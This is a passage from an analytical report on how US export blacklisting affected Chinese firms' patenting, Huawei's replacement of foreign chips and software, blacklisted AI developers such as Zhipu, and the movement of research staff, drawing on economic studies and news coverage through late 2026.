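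Total patent applications fell almost not at all at firms in the top tenth of their industry by past patents, but fell about 15% at the rest. Firms also lost less in industries where China already held a larger share of the most valuable patents, or where Chinese patents mostly cited other Chinese patents. So blacklisting seems to have hurt output least at the most capable firms, which are presumably the ones American officials worry about most.

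It is unclear whether the loss of American colleagues caused the fall in patents. The number of US-based inventors per patent fell after a listing, and even at firms that were never blacklisted, patenting rises and falls more closely with American collaboration than with European collaboration. But firms that invented with Americans probably also bought more American components and software, so losing those supplies may have caused the fall instead. They were also the firms most exposed to the China Initiative, which made American researchers wary of working with Chinese partners whether or not those partners were on a list.

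The word "collaboration" is also slightly misleading, because the database records where inventors live, not who employs them. If a Chinese company closed its own laboratory in California, the data would show a drop in American collaboration.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Cao and colleagues reported that blacklisted firms made up for some of the lost collaboration by working more with inventors in advanced Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea. In the revision, they found no significant increase, on average, in collaboration with these inventors.

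### Filing abroad and being cited

Blacklisted firms cut their applications to foreign and international patent offices by about 16%, a larger drop than in their applications overall. This may have little to do with research, because companies file patents in a foreign country to protect their sales there. A company that can no longer get the chips to make phones for Europe has less reason to patent phone technology there. Cao and colleagues mention this possibility.

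It also complicates their finding about quality. They judge a patent's quality by how often others cite it within three years, using citations from filings at the US, European and international offices because those offices keep better records. A firm that stops filing abroad could look less inventive on this measure even if its engineers did equally good work. The larger fall in citation-weighted patents therefore suggests a loss of quality but doesn't prove it.

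Counts of patent applications have the opposite weakness. A blacklisted firm that hopes for state support has good reason to file as many patents as it can, since officials can easily count them. Engineers who redesign a product around Chinese components will also generate patents, some for new ways of doing what the old product already did. If research budgets are roughly flat while applications rise sharply, the most likely explanation is that firms are getting more patents out of the same research, either because they have become more productive or because they are filing applications they wouldn't have bothered with before. Hayakawa and Yang found some evidence of higher labour productivity at blacklisted companies, but in only one of their two main comparisons.

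### How the effects change over time

Zhang and colleagues found that patent applications rose significantly in the same year as the listing. Research rarely leads to a patent that quickly, so companies may have hurried to file inventions they had already made, or their patenting may have been accelerating before the listing in a way the test for earlier trends did not detect. The increase grew for two more years and weakened in the third year after the listing. The data end in 2022, so the third-year estimate is based only on the few companies blacklisted by 2019.

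In the study by Cao and colleagues, applications for high-technology patents did not fall significantly until about two years after the listing. That delay makes sense if the listing interrupted research projects, because a firm can keep filing patents from finished projects for some time. Studies with only a year or two of data after a listing are therefore likely to miss such a fall.

There is some indirect evidence of a later recovery. Albertson and colleagues found that blacklisting reduced the value of firms' intangible assets by 61% on average, but that it began to recover in the fourth and fifth years. They suggest that new patents caused the recovery. However, intangible assets also include software, licences and the premium a company pays when it buys another business, and the data do not show which type of asset recovered.

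Most of these studies also end before the biggest wave of listings, in 2023 and 2024. Unlike the earlier firms, those blacklisted in 2024 had seen hundreds of others listed and had years to stockpile supplies, find Chinese suppliers and move their research away from American partners, so a listing may have disrupted their research less. But by then, wider US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had closed off many of the alternatives.

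### Effects on other firms' research

Blacklisting could also affect research at firms that are not on the list. Cao and colleagues identified 40 technology fields in which blacklisted firms were among the leading inventors or held more than a tenth of the patents. Other Chinese firms in those fields filed about 7% fewer patents after the listings than similar firms in other fields. The fall was concentrated among firms that had worked with American inventors, which suggests the listings made Americans more cautious about Chinese partners in general. Even after matching, the two groups differed somewhat in their earlier patenting, so this estimate is less reliable than the one for blacklisted firms.

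Patenting fell in fields that relied heavily on inventions from the affected fields, but rose in fields that supplied inventions to them. The rise is consistent with blacklisted firms starting to pay Chinese companies to develop things they used to buy from America.

Liu and colleagues found positive spillovers in a different group. They used customs records to identify the products that blacklisted firms had been importing from the United States, then found 491 publicly traded Chinese companies that imported the same products. These companies increased their research spending and patenting. They could still buy the American products legally, but they had just seen others lose access and may have wanted an alternative ready. Anwar and colleagues also report that the stimulus to innovation spread across the industries of blacklisted firms.

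These results could all be true. Companies that mainly bought American products had a reason to develop their own, while those that mainly shared research with Americans lost a source of ideas. The positive results also come largely from publicly traded companies, which can raise money for research more easily than most.

Cao and colleagues found no significant overall change in patenting among US firms in the affected fields. Patenting fell by about 6% among firms that had previously worked with Chinese inventors, but rose by about 23% among those that had not.

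Liu and colleagues found more damage among the American companies that had supplied the blacklisted firms. Their patents became less valuable and attracted fewer citations. Liu and colleagues measured a patent's value using estimates of how much a company's share price rises when it receives the patent. Those estimates reflect the profit investors expect from an invention, and a new chip design is worth less to a company that can no longer sell the chip to Huawei. The drop in citations is harder to explain by lost sales, though some of it may have occurred because Chinese engineers cited American patents less once they could no longer build products with American parts.

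## How blacklisted firms replace foreign technology

A blacklisted firm has to spend part of its research budget on indigenization, the replacement of foreign components, tools or software with domestic ones. Huawei is the best-documented case. By 2026, seven years after its listing, it was selling phones and AI processors built around chips from Chinese factories, though these chips were years behind those its American competitors could order from Taiwan. Blacklisted AI developers had an easier time at first because they could rent American chips, even though nobody could sell them those chips without a licence.

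### How engineers design out a foreign part

The quickest response is to stockpile foreign parts before restrictions take effect. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes Chinese companies doing this with Nvidia's AI chips whenever they expected new restrictions. Chinese firms also bought more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to an AI processor and feeds it data, before US controls took effect in December 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. But stockpiles go out of date. Most of Huawei's stored Samsung memory doesn't fit its newest processor, so Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it to make more of the previous model.

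While the stock lasts, engineers redesign the product around parts the firm can still get. Huawei did this with the Ascend 950, its main AI processor in 2026. A language model first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates its answer piece by piece, which mostly takes fast memory. Huawei had very little fast, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it designed one version of the chip, the 950PR, for processing prompts and saved the HBM for a second version, the 950DT. The 950PR probably uses a slower kind of memory that the Chinese company CXMT already made in large quantities. Epoch AI inferred much of this from the chip's specifications and a purported photograph.

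The firm also has to test its new suppliers' products, including their software tools. Chip designers depend on electronic design automation, software that lays out a chip and checks it before manufacture, and American companies dominate this market. In November 2026, Huawei presented a set of Chinese programs that it had linked together and tested on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). One program calculates how a chip's wiring affects its signals, and another checks that the power supply is reliable. The head of the company that wrote both called this the industry's first successful integration of a domestic tool chain. The analysts in Cao (2026), *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, still expect American dominance to be hard to break.

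New hardware also needs new software. Most AI researchers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. According to Epoch AI, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek was not on the Entity List, so the difficulty of replacing American technology also affected research at Huawei's customers.

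Then there is yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. It falls steeply with size, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model,

$$Y = e^{-DA},$$

where $D$ is the number of defects per square centimetre and $A$ is the area of the piece, or "die". With an invented defect rate of 0.2 per square centimetre, 26% of dies measuring 665 square millimetres would work, compared with 45% of dies measuring 400. Those are roughly the sizes of the dies in Huawei's best AI processor of 2025 and in the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yields as it came to depend more on a Chinese factory. The price is less room for circuits on each die.

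Yields improve with practice. The yield of Huawei's Ascend processors rose from 20% to 40% within a year, with a target of 60%, according to an early 2025 *Financial Times* report summarised by TechPowerUp. Tom's Hardware reported that only about one in five chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, was usable. But practice takes longer in China. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, while similar chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC take about three, according to Tom's Hardware. If a fault shows up only in the finished processor, Huawei's engineers wait more than twice as long as TSMC's would to learn whether a fix worked.

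Huawei has taken on many projects to replace technology it used to buy, including an operating system, design tools, its own versions of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and, according to SemiAnalysis, its own chip factories. Its accounts don't show how much of its growing research budget goes to this work. Nvidia buys its memory and leaves manufacturing to TSMC, so its engineers can concentrate on the processor and the software.

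Some of the work that blacklisting forces on firms produces new technology. Because each Ascend chip is weak, Huawei worked hard on connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive. Such systems also use more power and have more parts that can fail.

### Huawei's phones from 2019 to 2026

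Huawei lost Google's software first. After the listing in May 2019, Google stopped providing its apps and app store for new Huawei phones. Huawei could keep using the basic Android system because its code is open to everyone. The loss hardly mattered in mainland China, where phones already came without Google's apps. In Europe, a phone without Google Maps or the usual app store was much harder to sell.

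The loss of chip production was worse, because it affected phones everywhere. Huawei designed its own phone processors, called Kirin, but relied on TSMC to make the advanced ones. The listing did not initially reach TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but in May 2020 BIS applied a foreign direct product rule to Huawei, and TSMC stopped shipping to it that September. The last Kirin that TSMC made used a 5-nanometre process, the most advanced in mass production at the time. Smaller numbers mean more densely packed transistors, which can make a chip faster or more energy-efficient. For the next few years, Huawei used its stock of Kirin chips and bought American phone chips without 5G, which BIS licensed.

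Huawei announced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019 and moved its phones to it in 2021. The early phone versions could still run Android apps, so outside developers didn't need to rewrite theirs. In 2024 Huawei released a version without Android compatibility. Developers who want to reach its users now have to write and maintain a separate app, so thousands of other companies share the work of replacing Android.

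Huawei began using phone chips of its own design again in August 2023, when it launched the Mate 60 Pro with a 7-nanometre Kirin chip made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC has itself been on the Entity List since December 2020. It lacks extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, because export controls keep them out of China. Instead, it prints the finest layers in several passes on older deep ultraviolet machines. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error.

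SMIC was still working this way in October 2026. After launching the Mate 90 phones, Huawei's consumer chief Richard Yu acknowledged that China relies on the older machines while it tries to develop EUV equipment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). Huawei is trying to compensate with "LogicFolding", which spreads a circuit over more than one layer so signals travel shorter distances.

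Epoch AI classes SMIC's best mass-production process as 7-nanometre. So Huawei still can't fit transistors into a single layer of silicon as densely as in the chips TSMC supplied six years earlier.

### How far Huawei's AI chips are behind

Huawei designs the Ascend chips that many Chinese AI developers now use in place of Nvidia's. The table compares the two companies in 2026. JP Morgan estimated the manufacturing times. The other figures come from Epoch AI, which estimated production and took the chip specifications largely from the companies. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second, here at the low precision that developers often use to run finished models.

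| Measure in 2026 | Huawei and SMIC | Nvidia and TSMC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 2 petaflops (Ascend 950) | 13.5 petaflops (B300) | 6.8 times |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 4 terabytes a second (950DT) | 8 terabytes a second (B300) | 2 times |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million | 224 million | 2 times |
| Time from wafer to finished chip | About 8 months | About 3 months | 2.7 times |
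| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Total computing power, in units of one Nvidia H100 | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Total computing power matters most to a country that wants to train frontier models, and the total for Huawei's chips is less than 4% of the total for Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share could be as high as 6%. At the higher precision more common in training, the Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

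Huawei's disadvantage against Nvidia is smaller per dollar. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 costs $40,000, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei could therefore be fairly competitive in generating answers from finished models, where memory is usually the constraint. Its disadvantage is probably larger in practice than these specifications suggest, because its software uses the hardware less efficiently.

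Epoch AI's production estimate of 1.5 million processors may be too high. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned for at most 1.6 million dies in 2026, including some already in inventory. That is enough for about 800,000 of Huawei's current processors, which contain two dies each. The estimate does match a more favourable *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship. Peddie's (2026) *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not meet demand, even as it brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters.

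Much of this production still relies on foreign parts. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, according to a teardown. Huawei had obtained some TSMC dies through other firms, including the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. A chip that TSMC made for Sophgo was found in an Ascend processor, and BIS blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, BusinessWorld reported. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Chinese chipmakers typically pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market, according to TrendForce.

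Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggled memory or slower substitutes would raise that figure. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but Nvidia's chips are also improving. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

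### SenseTime, iFlytek and Zhipu

Chinese AI companies on the Entity List are the closest comparison to a blacklisted frontier developer. In October 2019, BIS listed SenseTime, best known for face recognition, and iFlytek, best known for speech recognition. It accused both of involvement in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

Neither company had to give up American chips. Gupta and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that both used the cloud company AI-Galaxy to access Nvidia's A100, which US rules had kept out of China since 2022. Those rules covered shipments of chips but not rented computing time. Blacklisted firms could also buy through unlisted subsidiaries. The suspended rule on companies half owned by blacklisted firms would close that second route.

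iFlytek also turned to Huawei. The two companies opened a large computing cluster in 2023, and iFlytek has trained its Spark language models on Ascend chips. This makes it an early example of a blacklisted developer training on a blacklisted supplier's hardware. Spark has found plenty of users in Chinese schools and offices, but it has not been among the leading models internationally.

iFlytek's revenue more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, although its profit fell. SenseTime sold shares in Hong Kong in 2021, then lost money every year through 2024, and its revenue was lower in 2024 than in 2021. Blacklisting does not explain all of this. SenseTime had depended heavily on selling surveillance and traffic systems to Chinese cities, which cut their spending, while iFlytek sold to a broader range of Chinese customers.

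Zhipu is a better comparison, because large language models were already its main business when BIS blacklisted it. The company grew out of Tsinghua University, and its investors have included Alibaba and Tencent. BIS added Zhipu and its subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated reason was that ten of the listed entities had advanced China's military modernization through AI research (*Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security*, 2025).

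Zhipu replied that the listing would "not materially affect our business", in a statement that Geopolitechs translated. This was plausible, although a company has every reason to tell its investors so. TechCentral (2025) points out that US controls on sales to China in general already limited Zhipu's access to the best AI chips. Zhipu had also just raised about $410 million.

Because of the listing, a supplier would still have needed a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to Zhipu. The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the general controls and was selling in China at the time. Tencent trained a large model on H20s in 2024, as Gupta and colleagues found in the model's published documentation.

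For at least a year after it was blacklisted, Zhipu could still raise money and release competitive models. In July 2025 it published GLM-4.5, a large language model that anyone can download. In January 2026 it sold shares in Hong Kong, despite heavy losses, and released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Training an image generator is a much easier test of Chinese hardware than training a frontier language model.

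BIS has blacklisted few other AI developers since. It added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that trains its own models, in March 2025. A US committee also approved listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that year, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The delay matters for Huawei, which depends on CXMT for memory.

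In June 2026, the Pentagon put Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop large models, on its list of Chinese military companies, as Frontado (2026) reported in *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*. That list does not bar chip sales to them. But in November 2026, BIS blacklisted seven companies over the risk of chip diversion, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

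Renting computing power is becoming harder for every Chinese developer. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. This is about 760 H100 chips, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster.

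Moonshot, a Chinese developer not on the Entity List, got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres abroad and relied on it to train its Kimi K3 model. It has already dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia, according to reporting that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*. SenseTime, iFlytek and Zhipu all built their models while they could still rent computing power, so their record may be a poor guide to what happens to a blacklisted developer that cannot.

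### The 2007 rule on dual-use exports

A much older American restriction gives better statistical evidence on whether losing foreign inputs leads firms to do more research. In June 2007, BIS began to require licences for certain "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses, if the exporter knew or should have known they were for military use in China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses how BIS drew up the list. The draft covered 77 product codes, but after public comments BIS removed 18 and restricted the other 59.

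The study follows Chinese firms through 2013 and compares those that had imported restricted products before 2007 with those that had imported only the removed products.

| Outcome | Effect on firms that had imported restricted products |
|---|---|
| Imports of these products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of these products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
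| Patent applications related to the restricted products | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Number of active inventors | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

Firms' total imports of these products fell by more than half, so they did not just switch to another foreign supplier. They also filed more patents in unrelated fields, which suggests that replacing foreign parts did not displace their other research. They could probably afford both because they kept nearly all their revenue, whereas the blacklisted firms that Albertson and colleagues studied lost more than half of theirs.

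Most of the evidence that innovation rose holds up under other methods, but the evidence for the 49% rise in research spending is weaker. When the researchers matched each affected firm with a similar one, patenting still rose significantly but research spending did not. Another method gave estimates of similar size, though fewer were statistically significant.

The Chinese government may also have caused some of the increase. In 2006 it adopted a 15-year science plan that promoted "indigenous innovation", with advanced chips and electronics among its priorities. BIS kept products on its list mainly for their military value, and the largest category it kept was electrical machinery and electronics, including semiconductors. Firms that imported such products may have been more likely to receive state research money. The study adjusts for differences in location, ownership, trade and tariffs,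 but not for research programmes that favoured particular industries.

The most striking result, for Chinese suppliers of the restricted products, also has the weakest evidence. Their related patent applications rose by 361%, but only from about one a year for every 50 suppliers to about one for every 11. The list of suppliers also comes from tax invoices that begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule. Some companies may appear in those invoices because they had successfully developed a substitute, while those that tried and failed had left the market.

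### Exploring new fields or refining old ones

Liu and Wen (2025), in *Does U.S. Entity List impel Chinese AI enterprises to exploratory innovation?*, studied 168 Chinese AI companies on the Entity List. They distinguish exploration, moving into technology that is new to the firm, from exploitation, getting more out of what the firm already knows. For an AI company, developing a new kind of model would be exploration, and adapting an existing face recognition system to another camera would be exploitation. A firm's patent count doesn't show whether it is doing the riskier, exploratory kind of research.

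Companies leaned more toward exploration if they were better at acquiring knowledge through joint work with Chinese universities, and less if they relied on Western patented technology. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that, after a listing, patenting fell mainly at firms that had invented with Americans.

These are correlations among companies that were all blacklisted, so they don't establish that blacklisting changed the balance between exploration and exploitation. Universities may also prefer to work with companies that already do exploratory research. Still, the pattern suggests that a developer's ability to keep doing original work after a listing depends on both the strength of the research community it can still reach and its supply of chips.

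### Did exclusion create a rival supply chain or delay one?

In June 2026, Huawei's chairman Xu Zhijun thanked the US government for enabling China's semiconductor supply chain "to truly grow" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*). Huawei has an obvious interest in persuading Washington that its sanctions backfired, but the remark has a sound economic argument behind it. As long as Huawei could order from TSMC, it had little reason to give its most demanding work to SMIC. After 2020 it had no choice, and SMIC gained a large customer that would pay for poor yields while SMIC learned.

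Chinese chipmakers' sales are consistent with this. SMIC earned a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). CXMT's revenue was about seven times its level a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Both articles come from Chinese state media and present the results as a victory over American controls. But a worldwide memory shortage had also pushed up CXMT's prices, and the AI boom would have brought Chinese chipmakers more orders anyway.

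The opposing view is that China was already building this industry and American restrictions slowed it down. Beijing set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. In 2018, before it was blacklisted, Huawei announced its first Ascend chips and released the first version of CANN. SMIC ordered an EUV machine from the Dutch company ASML that same year, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not let ASML deliver it. With that machine and the others it would presumably have bought, SMIC could probably make much denser chips today.

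Blacklisting has helped Chinese suppliers in some parts of the supply chain and delayed Chinese firms in others. It gave suppliers customers they would otherwise have won slowly or not at all, most clearly in phone chips, operating systems and design software. Huawei, for example, would probably not have funded a complete set of Chinese design tools while it could still buy American ones. The delay is clearest in manufacturing, where SMIC has spent years getting as much as it can out of old machines. In AI, the delay has so far mattered more than the help to suppliers, since Huawei has produced less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

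The new customers will probably stay even if Washington eases its restrictions. According to reporting summarised by Parekh, Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it was halting all sales to China.

Much of the delay, however, comes from controls on machines and memory that apply to China as a whole or to all its advanced chip factories. Blacklisting Huawei cut it off from TSMC, but the lack of EUV machines keeps SMIC from catching up. If the United States had blacklisted Huawei without restricting sales of chipmaking machines, SMIC would have gained Huawei's orders and could have bought the equipment to fill them.

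## What happens to research staff

A blacklisted firm cannot redesign its products around the parts it can still get unless it keeps the engineers who know how. After blacklisting, the law may forbid some of them to work for the firm, or the firm may no longer be able to pay them or use their work. They may leave because they disapprove of the firm or fear for their own reputation. They may also rally to the firm, and outsiders may join them.

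Most of the evidence on what happens to research staff covers whole industries or countries, so it is hard to apply to one blacklisted firm. An engineer can escape a firm's blacklisting by taking a job with a competitor in the same city, but a Russian programmer has to emigrate to escape sanctions on Russia.

### Americans in Chinese chip plants

In October 2022, new US rules on China's chip industry restricted people as well as goods. "US persons", a term that covers American citizens and green card holders, needed a licence to help Chinese factories develop or make advanced chips. According to Arnold & Porter (2022), the rules took effect in phases on 7, 12 and 21 October, with the restrictions on US persons starting on the 12th.

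Gordon (2022) reported that this could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives at Chinese technology companies and force some to choose between their citizenship and their job. Cao reported in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that several top executives at the affected companies had worked in the American chip industry and become US citizens before returning to China.

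Companies reacted within days. Yangtze Memory (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of memory chips, asked employees who were US citizens or green card holders to leave, according to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working*. Three American makers of chipmaking machines, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, began or prepared to withdraw their own employees from YMTC, BNN Bloomberg reported. So YMTC lost outside engineers who knew its machines as well as its own employees. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, and the Dutch company ASML suspended American employees, according to Mezha.Media.

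Nobody seems to have counted the departures. In Semiconductor Digest, the market research firm IDTechEx describes a wave of resignations, including by senior managers, at YMTC, the memory maker CXMT and other companies, but gives no numbers. Gordon's "hundreds" were people the rule might affect, and fewer may have left. TechSpot reports that the United States let some Americans continue working for Chinese chip companies.

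The episode shows that a legal bar can remove people almost immediately, regardless of what they want or what the firm offers them. But the rule applied to a type of factory, not to named firms, and YMTC was not yet on the Entity List. An ordinary listing does not by itself forbid Americans from taking jobs at the firm, although they could not bring controlled technology with them.

At American firms, nationality rules restrict foreigners through limits on deemed exports. The law firm Buchalter (2026) warns that these limits can cover certain AI training parameters as well as source code and chip designs. In June 2026, the US government went further and barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's own models. Such rules could harm American AI developers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes American strength in AI as built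 on Chinese talent.

### When a firm can't pay its researchers or use their work

Albertson and colleagues found that blacklisted Chinese firms employ about a third fewer people than they otherwise would. That is about 210 jobs at the average firm in their sample, which had 637 employees before its listing. Some of these are jobs the firm never created, not people it dismissed. The figure covers all staff, so it doesn't show whether firms protected their research staff. The publicly traded companies whose research budgets held steady probably did, at least for the first year or two.

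Even a firm that can afford its researchers may have no lawful way to use their work. Futurewei, Huawei's US research arm, cut more than 600 of its roughly 850 jobs in July 2019, two months after Huawei was blacklisted. Its laboratories could no longer send controlled technology to Huawei in China without a licence, which left much of their work without a purpose.

Huawei kept HiSilicon, its chip design arm in China, going for the three years in which no factory would make its most advanced phone chips. A company with smaller savings could hardly have gone on paying thousands of engineers during that time.

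### Russian developers after the invasion of Ukraine

The best-documented flight of technical staff followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) studied it using GitHub, a website where programmers share and work on code. He identified 15,543 active developers whose profiles listed a location in Russia in February 2021, then checked those profiles again in June and November 2022. For comparison, he did the same for 19,808 developers in ten nearby countries, such as Poland and Estonia.

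| Change in profile since February 2021 | Russia, June 2022 | Russia, November 2022 | Comparison countries, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists a new country | 7.4% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Lists no location or an invalid one | 11.3% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| Deleted | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

If Russians would otherwise have moved as often as their neighbours, about 1,300 of these developers left because of the war and its consequences. The true number could be much higher, because many of those who hid their location may also have emigrated, though others may have stayed in Russia and become more careful about what they published. The Russian government estimated that up to 10% of the country's IT specialists had left by December 2022.

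Russia also lost some of its best-connected programmers. Those who left had contributed more code before the war and worked with more people than those who stayed. Most of Russia's neighbours are small, so the arrivals made a large difference there. Wachs estimates that they increased the number of local developers by 42% in Armenia and 94% in Georgia.

But it would be a mistake to treat the 11.1% as a response to sanctions, because their effect can't be separated from that of opposition to the war or fear of conscription. About a third of the recorded moves appeared between June and November, a period that includes Russia's partial mobilization in September, though some people may have moved earlier and updated their profiles late. Men make up around 90% of open-source contributors by common estimates, so conscription threatened most of the people in the sample.

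In June 2022 the European Union sanctioned Arkady Volozh, the founder of Russia's largest internet company, Yandex, and he resigned as chief executive. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian investors. The parent kept several smaller businesses abroad, with more than a thousand staff, and became the AI infrastructure company Nebius. Exclusion helped to split the company, and part of its technical workforce went on to build computing power for Western customers. But the war affected Yandex in so many other ways that its experience is weak evidence of what a blacklisting alone would do.

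A blacklisted firm's losses could be smaller or larger than Russia's. The firm's staff don't face conscription, so they have less reason to leave. But leaving is much easier for them, because they can change employers without changing countries. If they do, the firm loses their skills but its home country doesn't.

### How Huawei kept and recruited researchers

Huawei responded to its listing by paying employees more. In November 2019 it announced a bonus of 2 billion yuan, or about $285 million, for some 90,000 employees who had helped it cope with the sanctions, partly by removing American components from its products. That was about 22,000 yuan each. Fortune (2019) reported that all 180,000 employees also received an extra month's salary.

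Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, set up a recruitment programme, usually called Genius Youth, in June 2019, a month after the listing. It looks for people with unusual achievements in fields such as mathematics, physics and computer science, and doesn't require high academic qualifications. It pays more than five times the going rate, according to *Huawei Offers Over Five Times the Going Salary to Lure Top Talent* (Yicai Global, 2023). *China's Huawei Lures PhD With USD289,038 Pay* (Zhang, 2020) reports that one computer scientist accepted 2 million yuan a year in 2020 after receiving offers from Tencent, Alibaba and IBM. So a blacklisted firm could still attract people whom other large technology companies wanted.

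The programme began small, with eight recruits in 2019 and five in 2020, according to KrASIA. By March 2022 Huawei put the total at more than 300, the South China Morning Post reported, but the company then had about 107,000 research employees. Even if all 300 earned 2 million yuan a year, they would have cost 600 million yuan, or about 0.4% of Huawei's research spending in 2021. The programme may have been worth more as publicity than as a source of engineers. Xiang Ligang, who founded a Chinese telecoms website, doubted that these recruits were significantly improving Huawei, and pointed out that the company had grown into a giant without many geniuses.

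Some recruits may have joined partly because of the sanctions. One told Global Times (*Huawei ramps up 'genius' hunt amid US chip ban*) that he hoped to help the company through its most difficult time, and that he cared more about a place to do long-term research than about his salary. But Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and a new employee on a very high salary has every reason to say this. Huawei's offers also make it impossible to tell how many people would have joined out of loyalty alone. Nor did loyalty keep every recruit at the company. Peng Zhihui, the programme's best-known recruit, left at the end of 2022 and co-founded a robotics company.

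Huawei is the only individual firm among the cases here that recruited heavily after a foreign government blacklisted it. It had enormous revenue and the support of its own government and most of the public. A smaller firm might appeal to patriotism just as strongly but couldn't match Huawei's salaries.

### What the China Initiative did to scientists

Exclusion can also damage research by making outsiders afraid to work with a firm. The best evidence on this fear comes from universities. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began investigating scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. Working with Chinese colleagues generally remained legal but became risky.

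Chinese and American scientists did less influential work after tensions rose between their countries. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese researchers who had often worked with Americans with others who had worked with Europeans. Citations of the first group's work fell by 6%, and the number of papers they published in top journals fell by about 9%. The losses were largest among the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison among American life scientists. Those who had published with colleagues in China wrote only 2.1% fewer papers in the field than those with other foreign co-authors, but citations of these papers fell by 10.1%.

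Chinese researchers seem to have found American co-authors hard to replace. If a team of four equal contributors loses an American and nobody takes over that share of the work, the loss is a quarter of a paper. Aghion and colleagues estimate a loss about four times as large in top journals, as if the team could not have written the paper at all. They calculate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, if American collaboration had not fallen. This is a rough extrapolation, and the estimated loss across all journals was only 4%.

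*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) reached a seemingly different conclusion, finding little or no fall in output among researchers in China who had relied on American science. But it identified these researchers by the work they had cited rather than by their collaborators, and researchers who can no longer work with Americans can still read American papers.

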